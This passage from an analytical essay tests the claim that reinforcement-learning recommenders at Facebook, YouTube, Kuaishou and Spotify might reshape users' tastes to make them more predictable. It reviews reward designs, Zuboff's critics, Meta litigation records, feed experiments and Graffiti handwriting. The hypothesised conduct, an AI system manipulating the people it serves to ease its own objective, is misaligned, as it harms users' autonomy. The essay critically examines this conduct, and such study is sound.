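Suppose a man is very likely to click a notification but would open Facebook tonight anyway. A system that relied on predicted clicks would send it. The Q-network might estimate a value of 5.1 for sending it and 5.0 for dropping it, and the notification would be dropped because the difference is so small.

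Before training, engineers can run a tool that checks whether any feature of the user's situation both depends on the system's actions and predicts reward. If none does, the problem fails the check, and a bandit algorithm may be enough. The path from the system's actions through such a feature to reward is almost the same one that makes an instrumental control incentive possible. But the feature could be as trivial as the number of notifications a person has already received today, so a problem can pass the check without involving anyone's preferences.

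A second Facebook system chose notifications for page administrators, using several weeks of data and hundreds of features. Gauci and colleagues say that counting rewards over this period let the model identify administrators who intended to stay active. The model could therefore increase its long-term reward by learning about administrators, without changing them.

In a live test, the first system initially performed about as well as its predecessor, then did better as engineers retrained it each day on data from its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues attribute the improvement to the better data, which is plausible because a model trained on another system's records often misjudges unfamiliar actions. The results could also have looked similar if users were slowly changing their habits, and the paper describes no test that would distinguish between the two explanations.

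### YouTube's early experiments

In 2019 Google engineers described a YouTube recommender trained with REINFORCE, the same basic method as the plain learner in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. It chose from millions of videos using a summary of the person's past activity. Its training added up rewards over the next four to ten hours, so it could credit a video for what the person watched later that evening but not for an interest that began a month later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the recommender raised viewing time by 0.85% in live tests.

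*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a YouTube experiment in which a new system maximised total engagement over a period of days, whereas the existing one ranked videos by immediate expected engagement. The new system estimated how likely a person was to click a video and how much engagement would follow if they did. An auditor with both estimates could look for videos that ranked highly despite a low chance of a click, then test whether those videos changed people.

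### Training on return visits

Kuaishou went further and trained a recommender to bring people back sooner. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system penalized mainly for the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. Its discount factor is 0.95 per session, so a visit 14 sessions away counts about half as much as the present one. In the earlier example of investing in one user, the break-even discount factor was lower, at 0.912.

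The system has only crude means of changing anyone. It sets eight weights, each between 0 and 4, that combine predictions of watching, liking, following and so on into a score for each video. The app then shows the six videos with the highest scores. The system cannot single out a topic such as chess and keep a viewer on it, but it could learn to give more weight to follows if people who follow more accounts return sooner.

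The reward also weakens the incentive to make lasting changes in users' habits. To reduce noise, the engineers divide the actual time until a user returns by a predicted time. If a user who used to return after 24 hours starts returning after 12, the ratio is 0.5 at first. Once the predicted time also falls to 12 hours, the ratio returns to 1 and the change brings no further reward.

In live use, the gap between the two groups in how often people opened the app grew for 80 days, rose sharply over the next 20 and settled at 0.45%. Daily active users rose by 0.2% and next-day retention by 0.053%. Cai and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the system's training, but it would also fit people gradually forming a habit. Showing both groups the same feed for a period could have tested this, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

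YouTube's newer ranking system, the Learned Ranking Function, optimises a measure of long-term satisfaction. It considers each video as the viewer works down the page and ranks it by

[chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving the page)] × lift,

where lift is the later reward if she clicks the video, minus the later reward if she leaves without clicking anything. Suppose the chance of leaving is 10%. A video with a 20% chance of a click and a lift of 10 scores 6.7, and one with a 30% chance and a lift of 6 scores 4.5 (invented figures). The video she is less likely to click goes first.

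This kind of sacrifice could indicate deliberate shaping of a user's wants, but it could equally come from recommending a good documentary series that leaves them unchanged. Two features of the design also limit what the system can learn. It trains on records from the past few days, so it can't learn to make changes that increase reward only weeks later. It also assumes that later reward depends only on the video a person clicks, so it ignores the effect of videos she saw and skipped. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the polarising posts affected users mostly by being seen, so this system would have had trouble learning to use them.

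Wu and colleagues report a gain in satisfaction of 0.21% from the first version and a further 0.66% from an improved model of clicks.

Engineers also give a reason for longer horizons that conflicts with Russell's argument. *RecoMind* (2025), which describes training for satisfaction within a session on a video platform, says that short-term optimisation can produce repetitive and narrow content because it neglects what keeps people engaged. If that is right, a longer horizon may make a feed more varied. The effect would depend on whether users' boredom hurts the platform more than their unsettled tastes do.

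Long-horizon training from old records is also poor at evaluating strategies that depend on situations the old system rarely produced. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) adjusts for the new system choosing different items from the old one, but not for how often the new system would put users in a given situation, which the paper says nobody can compute in practice. If a strategy works only once a viewer has become fixed on chess, and the old feed rarely produced such viewers, the records hold little evidence that the strategy works.

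### Feeds that generate recommendations

Since 2025 Kuaishou has also used a generative recommender, which produces a code for the next video instead of scoring a list. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) recognises a feedback loop in the company's data, since a model trained only on past displays learns what the previous recommender selected. It presents reinforcement learning as the way to do better than that recommender.

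Both versions of OneRec use reinforcement learning, but this does not imply that they plan, because their rewards are short-term. In the first, the reward for each video is a score from another network that predicts the user's immediate responses. In the second, which the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes, it depends on how long the user plays the video compared with videos of similar length in her history. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch by this measure get +1, videos she marks as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0. The engineers chose playing time to serve a long-term goal, because it is closely correlated with time in the app and with LT7.

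No single update therefore reflects the incentive to change users, though product tests could still reveal it. If a user started playing everything for longer, her history would soon contain longer plays, and the reward would fall back. The report records fewer views of new videos and a higher cluster density, which suggests a more concentrated feed. Such a feed could narrow people's behavior without changing their preferences.

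| System | What earns reward | How far ahead | Information about the person | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications, 2018 | Interactions and activity, less a charge for sending | Past the next response, with no published figure | Features of the person and the notification | "Significant", with no figure |
| YouTube REINFORCE, 2019 | Viewing and other activity | 4 to 10 hours | Past activity | 0.85% more viewing time |
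| Kuaishou retention, 2023 | Early return, plus watching and interactions | Many sessions, at a discount of 0.95 each | Age, gender, location, past activity | 0.45% more app openings |
| YouTube ranking, 2024 | Satisfaction with videos watched | A few days | Predicted responses, demographics | 0.21%, then 0.66% more satisfaction |
| OneRec-V2, 2025 | Long plays by the person's own standard | The current video | A long viewing history | 0.23% more time in the app |

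The first four designs could reward a change in users if it improved their target measure soon enough. The papers on all five evaluate the systems by activity, viewing, retention or satisfaction, and none describes a test of whether users had become easier to predict.

OneRec-V2 does offer a rare look at how much room is left for better modelling. Its engineers trained models of different sizes on the same data and fitted their log loss with the formula

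loss = 3.13 + 3660 ÷ N^0.489,

where N is the number of parameters. Going from 0.1 billion parameters to 8 billion cut the loss from 3.57 to 3.19. By the formula, a model of unlimited size would reach only 3.13, so larger models have little left to gain. This bears on Groff's objection that ordinary matching offers far more than changing people does, since the gains from one kind of learning are running out. But 3.13 is a floor for a fixed amount of data. More records, or better information about each person, could lower it with no change in anybody. OneRec already has a method for compressing histories of up to 100,000 videos.

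### Zuboff's thesis and her critics

Engineering papers describe a system's reward but reveal less about what the company hopes to achieve. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist and emerita professor at Harvard Business School, argues that technology firms collect more data about people than they need to run their services, turn it into predictions of behaviour and sell those predictions to businesses that want certainty about customers. In her account, competition first pushes firms to gather more data, and more intimate data, and then to influence behaviour, because they can predict behaviour most reliably when they have caused it. The market therefore gives executives a reason to want predictable users, whereas Russell's algorithm could produce them without anyone wanting that result.

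Zuboff's main evidence includes two Facebook experiments. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, the company showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, along with pictures of friends who said they had voted. The researchers estimated that this produced some 340,000 extra votes. In 2012 Facebook altered the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 people's feeds and found a slight change in the words they used. Zuboff also describes Pokémon Go, a mobile game whose maker charged businesses for players' visits to their premises. This example is the closest of the three to her thesis, because the businesses were paying for behaviour that the game had prompted.

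Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff puts too much faith in the companies' sales talk. He argues that much of what looks like persuasion is finding the few people who already want a fridge or lean towards a conspiracy theory, and that techniques that do sway people tend to lose their effect as people get used to them. He attributes the companies' power to monopoly, which lets them decide what people find and makes it hard for people to leave.

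In *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020), Tim Hwang, who previously worked on AI policy at Google, compares online advertising to the mortgage market before 2008 because buyers in both cannot easily see the quality of what they are buying. Many ads appear where nobody looks at them, and software produces some of the clicks. If he is right, advertisers' spending is poor evidence that platforms can control behaviour.

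Zuboff's side can answer that small effects still matter to a firm with billions of users. The 340,000 votes came from changing the behaviour of about one person in 180. A firm also doesn't have to change anyone's mind, since a reminder or a discount at the right moment may be enough. And if its methods are weak, it has a reason to improve them.

I find this answer convincing about influence but not about predictability. A campaign might gladly pay for a reminder that raises someone's chance of voting from 50% to 50.5%, even though her choice remains almost exactly as hard to predict as before.

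### What company documents record

A confidential Facebook sales pitch is the document that comes closest to Zuboff's thesis. The Intercept (2018) reported that Facebook was offering advertisers targeting based on how people would behave, what they would buy and what they would think. Facebook called the service "loyalty prediction". TechNewsWorld explains that a company could learn which customers were starting to think about leaving and offer them perks to stay. According to MIT Technology Review, the data included location, video use and how similar people were to their friends.

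Facebook replied that, like other ad platforms, it used machine learning to show the right ad to the right person. MarTech's *Facebook’s secret ‘Loyalty Prediction’ ad tool anticipates future user behavior & purchases* adds that the company denied using FBLearner Flow, the prediction software described in the report, for marketing.

The pitch shows Facebook selling forecasts so that advertisers could act on them, which supports part of Zuboff's argument. But the advertiser pays in the hope of making the forecast wrong, by keeping a customer who was expected to leave and selling her more. A hospital does something similar when it arranges extra care for a patient who seems likely to return. The customer may become more predictable if she stays, but Facebook does not offer that in the pitch. As Doctorow would point out, a sales document is also weak evidence that the service worked.

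Lawsuits over social media addiction have since made many more documents public, mostly from Meta, Facebook's parent company. Tech Times' *Did Meta Target Teens?* (2026) describes emails from 2015 and 2017 about winning more teenage users and increasing the time users spent on its platforms. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, acknowledged in court that earlier goals had emphasised engagement, but said the company had since moved towards healthier use. According to a memo described in Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep using Instagram as people were to keep using rival apps.

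Other documents show that in 2018 Facebook researchers proposed a public audit of features such as autoplay and endless scrolling (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*). They suspected that some features could "promote frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors". Some employees worried that an outside expert might recommend changes that product teams would refuse to make. Meta never carried out the audit, though a spokesperson said that other research had led to changes such as parental controls. In a separate exchange, quoted in the title of The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026), employees joked about being drug dealers.

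Automatic behaviour is usually easy to predict, so this proposal is the closest thing in the documents to Russell's claim. It shows that people inside the company foresaw that the product might form habits its users did not want. But the researchers raised this as a possible harm, not as a way to make forecasting easier.

Courts have begun to act on such records. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million, with Meta liable for 70%. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million, according to The Indian Express' *Major trial for Meta, large question for Big Tech*. A trial also began that month in which four states accuse the company of deliberately making its products addictive for children. During opening arguments, the court heard about one document describing teenagers as "hooked" and another describing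 young users as "the best ones", according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). Negligence requires only that a company failed to take reasonable care, so the Los Angeles verdict does not establish what anyone at Meta or YouTube intended.

The records show in detail that companies pursued users' time and return visits, and the loyalty pitch shows the pursuit of sales. More predictable users are not listed as a goal in any of them. This is weaker evidence against such a goal than it may seem, because the plaintiffs' lawyers were looking for proof of addiction and harm to children and had little reason to present a memo about forecast accuracy. Launch reports from long product tests would be more informative, since they would show whether a company had ever kept a version because its users became steadier.

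## What experiments on feeds have found

Company papers mostly report whether a new feed raised viewing time or return visits. Academic experiments have also measured people's judgements, their opinions and the variety of what they consume. A feed could change any of these without making a person easier to predict, so each result needs checking against the claim it is cited for.

### Ratings that move towards a prediction

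The earlier click example depends on the assumption that people move towards a forecast about them. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested this assumption in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*. In the first, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Most of them also saw an invented prediction of their own rating, either 1.5 or 4.5. Among people who saw a confidently worded prediction before the episode, the average rating was 2.78 after the low prediction and 3.48 after the high one, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. People who saw no prediction gave an average of 3.22.

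The effect was about as large when people saw the prediction after the episode, so the prediction probably didn't change how they experienced the show. The researchers think that people adjust towards the number while deciding on an answer. But people don't follow every number they see. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap between high and low predictions shrank to 0.25 points and was no longer statistically significant.

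In the second experiment, a working recommender chose a show that each of 197 people had not seen. Some people saw the recommender's true prediction for it, some saw a number 1.5 points too high or too low, and the rest saw no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 points above the true prediction in the high group and 0.12 points below it in the low group. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each extra point in the displayed number raised their ratings by 0.35 points on average. This response is stronger than the one assumed in the click example, where a 10-point rise in the forecast moved people by 2 points. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), concludes that the effect is continuous and linear.

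These experiments also allow a rough check on predictability, which the researchers did not make. If people average their own opinion with the number on the screen, showing them an accurate prediction should bring their ratings closer to it. The published averages and standard deviations give the mean squared error of the recommender's predictions in each case.

| Experiment | Prediction hidden | Accurate prediction shown |
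|---|---|---|
| Television shows | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Jokes | 1.15 | 0.98 |

Showing the prediction lowered the error by 14% for jokes and slightly raised it for television. The result for jokes is weak evidence because only about half the participants rated any jokes without a prediction, they rated those jokes last, and several ratings from one person are not independent. If people had simply averaged their own opinion with the displayed prediction, giving the prediction a weight of 0.35, the error would have fallen by 58%. The displayed predictions clearly shifted people's ratings but did much less to make them predictable.

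Biased ratings are a problem for a platform that trains on them, even if nobody's tastes have changed. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* shows that they affect how accurate a recommender appears to be. Correcting the ratings afterwards worked badly, most likely because the bias differs between people and between items. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) changed the display instead and found that graphical ratings reduced the bias but did not remove it.

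### Films that people had not yet seen

A field experiment can show whether recommendations change people's behavior as well as their ratings. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports one on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. In each group, they randomly assigned one film that the site could recommend, one that would appear only in surveys and one that they would leave alone. The analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021.

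Users watched 1.2% of the films that the researchers left alone. Including a film in a survey raised this share by 0.2 percentage points, and making it eligible for recommendation added another 1.8, for a total of about 3.2%. These figures use the stricter of two measures of viewing and cover only trios in which the site had shown at least one film. Reminding people that a film exists therefore explains little of the effect.

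Recommending a film also led people to look for information about it, raising the chance that they opened its details page from 1.2% to 5.7%. But it had little effect on their beliefs. On average, it did not make them more certain how much they would like the film or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. Only people who had been very uncertain moved closer to the prediction, and even the most uncertain moved by only about 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 5.

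The laboratory study and the MovieLens surveys measured different things, so their results are not necessarily inconsistent. The laboratory participants gave their ratings soon after seeing a predicted number. The MovieLens surveys hid the site's predictions and asked about the film again on a later visit. They also left out anyone who had watched the film in the meantime, which probably excluded the people the recommendation had influenced most. The comparison suggests that a displayed number loses much of its influence once people can no longer see it, though no single experiment has tested this.

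Watching a film had a wider effect than seeing it recommended, because it made people less uncertain about similar films. People tend to choose films they feel sure about, so one successful recommendation could lead to a run of similar choices. Aridor and colleagues had used this mechanism in an earlier simulation, which they built to explain a 2014 finding by Nguyen and colleagues that people's choices grew more alike over time even without recommendations. The mechanism also fits Groff's example of the YouTube channel.

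The recommendations made viewing harder to predict in one sense and easier in another. As the chance that a user watches a given film rises from 1.2% to 3.2%, the entropy of that yes-or-no outcome rises from 0.09 to 0.20 bits, so it becomes harder to forecast. But if we knew that she had watched one film from a trio and had to guess which, we would be right a third of the time without recommendations and about 55% of the time by always guessing the recommended film. This gain would exist only while the site kept recommending films. The experiment had no later period without recommendations, so it could not test for a lasting gain.

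Data from the same site also show how much a recommender can still learn about its users without changing them. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared users' forecasts of their own ratings with the forecasts of several recommenders. The users' forecasts correlated at 0.69 with the ratings they later gave, against 0.34 for MovieLens and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. People evidently know things about their tastes that their records do not contain, so part of what looks like irreducible error would disappear if the platform asked them. But users ignored 98.8% of the requests for a forecast, and the few who answered may know their own tastes unusually well.

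### Does personalisation narrow what people consume?

Spotify ran the largest of the experiments on variety. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them had a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age, gender and country.

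Personalisation raised the number of podcasts played by 29%. Among people who played at least one, the entropy of their listening across Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.5% lower in the personalised group, meaning that individuals listened to a narrower range. But variety across the whole group rose by 6%, because individuals differed more from one another.

Holtz and colleagues warn that the 11.5% is not a causal effect on individuals, because personalisation also changed who was listening. Nearly all the extra listening came from people who would otherwise have played nothing. They played about 1.5 podcasts each, which leaves little room for variety. Suppose 100 people would have listened anyway, with an average entropy of 0.50, and personalisation attracts another 20 with an average of 0.20. The overall average falls 10%, to 0.45, even though nobody's listening has become less varied.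 If we instead count everyone, giving those who played nothing an entropy of zero, personalisation appears to increase variety.

The shelf also changed people's listening in other parts of the app, where both groups had the same experience. This comes closer to a test under equal conditions than most feed experiments do. But it doesn't show a change in taste, since someone who discovers a podcast on the shelf can search for it the next day.

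*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) used the records of more than 100 million paying users from July 2019. It placed every song in a mathematical space where songs that often share a playlist lie close together, then measured how close each user's songs were to the average position of that user's songs. Unlike entropy, this measure distinguishes a listener who alternates between two Beatles songs from one who alternates between funk and Gregorian chant.

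People usually chose much more varied songs for themselves than algorithms chose for them. As people's listening became more varied, they tended to rely less on the algorithms. Neither pattern shows what caused what. Someone who wants background music for work may pick an automatic playlist because it is consistent, and someone who has become curious about jazz may start searching for it herself.

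The study is more informative about how much a narrow listener is worth to Spotify. After allowing for how much people listened, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service. In a randomised test, Anderson and colleagues also found that ranking songs by relevance mattered much more to listeners with narrow tastes. So narrow listeners respond better to accurate recommendations, as Russell's argument requires, but they may also leave sooner. In the two-mood example, a small rise in departures cancelled the benefit of a settled user. Narrowing listeners' tastes would lose Spotify money if variety itself keeps people subscribed, but would cost it less if variety is only a sign of enthusiasm for music.

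Other trials have found effects in different directions. According to Holtz and colleagues, Claussen and colleagues found that personalisation reduced the variety of each person's choices on a website, including in sections the site did not personalise. Lee and Hosanagar found that introducing a recommender left individual variety the same or raised it, while total sales became more concentrated. The comparison group probably explains some of the difference. Someone with no recommender may buy only what she already knows, so almost any suggestion broadens her choices. A list of popular podcasts, however, already covers many subjects, and tailoring it to one person can easily narrow it. The trials also used different algorithms and definitions of variety.

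*Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, divided listeners into four types and found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could push variety in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener. It also found that French radio stations generally repeated songs more than listeners did, though the stations often played more music by less popular artists. A listener who swaps the radio for a narrow automatic playlist may therefore hear less repetition.

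Shops have made the most extensive comparisons of personalised and unpersonalised versions. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment at Wayfair, an online furniture shop, in which 95% of customers saw personalised recommendations and 5% saw popular products. Personalisation led people to search and click more, and to buy more often. The extra searching suggests that personalisation did not make customers passive, though each search may still have been easier to predict. The survey also covers a six-week study of Spotify users by Liang and Willemsen, in which an early increase in exploration gradually faded. In a two-week trial, that increase could have looked like a lasting change.

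### Why variety and predictability differ

All these studies measure the mix of things a person consumes, but not the order or circumstances in which she consumes them. Suppose one listener plays a different category of podcast each day of the week, on the same timetable all year. Her listening is as varied as seven categories allow, yet anyone who knows the timetable can predict the next category with certainty. A second listener plays only true crime, but picks at random from a thousand episodes. Her listening has no variety across categories, yet no system can predict her next episode correctly more than 0.1% of the time.

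A recommender could make the first listener less varied without making her more predictable, because her choice of category was already certain. It could also make someone both more varied and more predictable, for example by getting him to play whatever new release it puts at the top of the page each Friday.

Across large groups, though, people with less varied habits do tend to be more predictable. Xu and colleagues (2026) found this when they compared users who seek more novelty with those who seek less. Narrower listening in the Spotify experiment is therefore some evidence of greater predictability, but it is weak because a comparison between different people does not show what happens when a feed narrows one person's choices.

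How predictable users appear also depends on how long their behavior is recorded. Xu and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on recommendation lists, describe research on electronic payments which found that customers were hard to predict in the short run but visited shops very regularly over longer periods. A two-week trial may be too short to reveal such a pattern, whether or not the recommender has strengthened it.

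None of the experiments described here measured predictability itself on random slates. Such a study may exist, but Xu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "only a tiny amount of work" had examined the predictability of recommender systems, and most of the work they list estimates accuracy limits from existing records.

### Opinions on Facebook, Instagram and X

Russell argues that the feed makes people's political views more extreme, and that people with extreme views are easier to predict. Researchers have tested the first claim much more than the second.

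The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election and were published in 2023. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) recounts that Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Polarised and extreme attitudes did not fall, although the theory of echo chambers predicts that they would. Guess and colleagues reduced the number of reshared posts and also found no reduction in polarised opinions. These results are evidence against feeds having a strong effect on polarisation that disappears once the feed changes. They are weaker evidence about how the participants had formed their views, because the platforms had already been choosing posts for many of them for years.

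In a later experiment on X, the effect of switching feeds depended on which feed people had been using. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

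The researchers also found that the algorithmic feed favoured conservative posts and gave political activists more prominence than traditional news outlets. People who received it began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after going back to the chronological feed. Because the accounts they followed had changed, switching the algorithm off did not restore the feed they would have had without it.

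This would explain a null result in any trial that only removes or weakens an algorithm. If a feed shifts opinions during a person's first months and has little effect later, an experiment on established users would find no effect from changing the feed, even though the feed had shaped their views. The experiments agree on polarisation, since the X trial also found no effect on hostility between the parties. The conservative shift is a different outcome, and it happened on a different platform with a different mix of content.

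The date of a trial may matter too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* simulates the switch to a chronological feed, using records of who retweeted whom. In about a third of the months it covered, the chronological feed increased engagement instead of reducing it. If real users respond the same way, a seven-week trial could find opposite effects on engagement depending on when it ran.

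Newer work tests feeds that researchers have designed to improve on existing ones. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) assigned consenting users either to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, four meant to reduce polarisation and one meant to increase knowledge of the news. It combined behavioural records with several rounds of surveys, and registered ten main outcomes in advance, including polarisation, empathy between groups, mental health and engagement.

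Even a clear shift in opinion doesn't show whether people have become more predictable. If a feed leads a left-wing reader who used to click 5% of conservative posts to click 30% of them, it has moved her views a long way and made her response to those posts harder to forecast. The conservative shift on X may have made some people more predictable and others less so, depending on where they started.

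### Are extreme users easier to predict?

None of these experiments compared how well a model could forecast the clicks of people with extreme views and people with moderate views. The closest evidence is about unusual taste, which is not the same as extremism. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) measured how far each person's ratings of places differed from the average rating, and treated people with unusual tastes as likely to be harder to predict. Its new method, which generates explanations to help forecast ratings, improved accuracy most for those people, as one would expect if ordinary recommenders predict them poorly.

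That seems to contradict Russell, but a politically extreme person can be typical of people who share her politics. A recommender can forecast her clicks from the records of thousands of similar partisans. It has much less data for predicting somebody whose views combine positions that rarely occur together, even if each position is moderate.

Interest in politics also complicates the comparison. The table shows the average variance of clicks (lower means easier to predict) for each of four invented readers on a feed split equally between left-wing and right-wing posts.

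| Reader | Clicks left-wing posts | Clicks right-wing posts | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing partisan who ignores the other side | 60% | 2% | 0.13 |
| Left-wing partisan who also clicks posts that anger her | 60% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Moderate who follows politics | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Moderate who avoids politics | 2% | 2% | 0.02 |

The first partisan and the keen moderate click about equally often, and the partisan is easier to predict, as Russell says. But a partisan who also clicks on posts that anger her is harder to predict than the moderate. The moderate who avoids politics is the easiest to predict, but she is worth very little to a platform that sells political engagement. So Russell's claim could be true of some extreme users and false of others, and the average would depend on how many people of each kind a platform has.

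A direct test would show random sets of political posts to people across the political range, then compare forecasting errors among those with similar click rates. If the extreme users were more predictable, researchers would still need to follow people whose views had changed, because partisans may have been just as predictable before they became partisans. In that case, pushing a moderate to an extreme would not make that person easier to predict.

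### What these trials could reveal about deliberate shaping

The table compares the main experiments with the two requirements for deliberate simplification: people must change under equal conditions, and the gain from predictability must cause that change.

| Experiment | Evidence under equal conditions | Evidence on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed ratings | Some ratings had no prediction beside them, but only during the experiment | None, because the researchers chose the numbers |
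| MovieLens | Surveys hid the site's predictions, but everybody received recommendations | None, because the trial did not vary what the recommender gained |
| Spotify podcasts | Listening elsewhere in the app, without a forecasting test | None, because the recommendations stayed fixed throughout |
| Facebook and Instagram | Surveys of opinion | None, because the trials changed the content and not the reward |
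| X | Surveys of opinion, while people followed different accounts | The shift outlasted the feed, which a side effect could also do |

The podcast trial is the clearest case of narrowing that the system could not have learned as a strategy during the experiment. The system made its recommendations from data collected beforehand and never updated them, and the shelf disappeared once a person had played or followed any podcast. The narrowing came from matching podcasts to people's existing tastes. This doesn't rule out deliberate shaping in other feeds, but it shows that narrower consumption alone doesn't prove it.

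Turning an algorithm off has a similar limitation, because it removes the side effects along with any strategy. A platform could tell the two apart with the test described earlier, which scores a second recommender as if people had not changed. The participants would need to be new to the service, since the X trial suggests that long-standing users may already have changed in ways that a new feed does not undo.

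Measuring the outcome would be comparatively easy. A thousand people in each group, looking at eight items each, could provide the 7,200 displayed items that the earlier log-loss example required. An actual study would need more, because answers from the same person tend to be similar and some people would drop out. But a study that already surveys its participants several times, as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* did, could add a short random slate to each survey.

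## When people adapt to the machine: handwriting, speech, driving and text

In feed experiments, researchers have to infer from clicks or surveys whether people have changed. Changes are easier to detect with handwriting software and phone keyboards, because researchers can compare the letters and words people produce under different conditions. With some of these systems, users are openly asked to behave in a way the machine can handle, while others change what people do without anyone asking them to.

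### Writing for the recogniser

In the 1990s, people could write on pen-based handheld computers in two ways. Apple's Newton was designed to recognize ordinary handwriting. Palm's Graffiti required people to write each letter as a single stroke in a special alphabet. Newton owners could use Graffiti too.

*The Immediate Usability of Graffiti* (MacKenzie and Zhang, 1997) explains why ordinary letters are hard for software. Someone who writes an "l" may be about to cross it to make a "t". The software can wait until the pen moves to the next box or the writer pauses, but people find both unnatural. In Graffiti, lifting the pen normally ends the letter, so the software doesn't have to infer where one letter stops and the next begins.

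The shapes of the letters matter as well, as a simple model shows. Suppose the software measures several features of each stroke, and a person's attempts at a letter scatter around its ideal shape with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. Two equally common letters have ideal shapes a distance d apart, and the software picks the nearer one. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the software confuses the two letters with probability

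Φ(−d/2σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If d is 2σ, the software is wrong 16% of the time. If d is 4σ, it is wrong 2.3% of the time. With a whole alphabet, the chance of misreading a letter is at most the sum of these probabilities over all the other letters.

A designer can reduce errors by making the letter shapes more distinct, using fewer shapes or getting people to write more consistently. Ordinary handwriting makes all three difficult, because people write the same letter in several ways and some versions look like other letters. MacKenzie and Zhang describe three similar strokes that somebody might make for an N. Graffiti recognizes one as N, one as W and one as H, so people have to learn to write the first.

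Twenty-five people who had never used a pen-based computer studied a chart of the strokes for one minute, then wrote the alphabet five times. They wrote it five more times after five minutes of practice, and another five a week later, with no practice in between. The software recognised 86% of the letters in the first round and 97% in each of the other two, weighted by how common each letter is in English. If errors are independent, raising accuracy from 86% to 97% raises the chance that a five-letter word comes out right from 47% to 86%.

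The software was the same in all three tests, so the whole improvement came from the people. In an earlier test, Microsoft's character recogniser stayed at about 92% accuracy while people wrote phrases for 20 minutes. The comparison is rough because writing the alphabet is a different task from writing phrases.

Most of Graffiti's letters required little adjustment, since 21 of the 26 match an ordinary capital or small letter. A few, such as V, went against people's habits. Graffiti recognised only 36% of users' Vs after a minute of study and 92% after practice, but 81% a week later.

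An alphabet that takes more effort to learn can also let people write faster. Unistrokes, an earlier single-stroke alphabet, uses five basic strokes in various directions and rotations, with straight lines for five of the most common letters. Few of its letters look familiar. In *Graffiti vs. Unistrokes* (Castellucci and MacKenzie, 2008), people used one of the two alphabets for twenty sessions. Graffiti users went from 4.0 to 11.4 words a minute, while Unistrokes users reached about 16.

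Adapting to the machine doesn't always benefit the person, though. In *Comparing the Immediate Usability of Graffiti 2 and Virtual Keyboard*, Költringer and Grechenig found that novices were significantly slower with Graffiti 2 than when they tapped letters on a screen.

Graffiti fits the definition of deliberate simplification, because its designers asked for special strokes that software could read more reliably than ordinary handwriting. But it only reduces uncertainty about which letter a stroke stands for. It doesn't make the writer's next letter, or what she wants to say, any easier to predict.

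### Grammars of action

Like Graffiti's users, people in many workplaces change what they do to suit a computer. *Surveillance and capture*, a 1994 paper by the computer scientist Philip Agre, contrasts two ways of thinking about privacy. The surveillance model uses visual metaphors such as Big Brother and draws on the history of secret police. The capture model draws on the practice of computing, in which organisations rearrange people's activities so that computers can track those activities as they happen.

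In *Changing Places*, Agre (2001) explains how this works, using a library as one example. An analyst first divides the activity into basic actions, such as checking out a book, returning it and declaring it missing. She then writes what Agre calls a grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted sequence of actions. Next, the library makes its readers follow the grammar, perhaps by using a theft detector and a guard at the door to stop anyone leaving with a book they haven't checked out. It records each action by scanning bar codes on the books. Once the records build up, the library can use them for purposes ranging from giving advice to marketing and surveillance.

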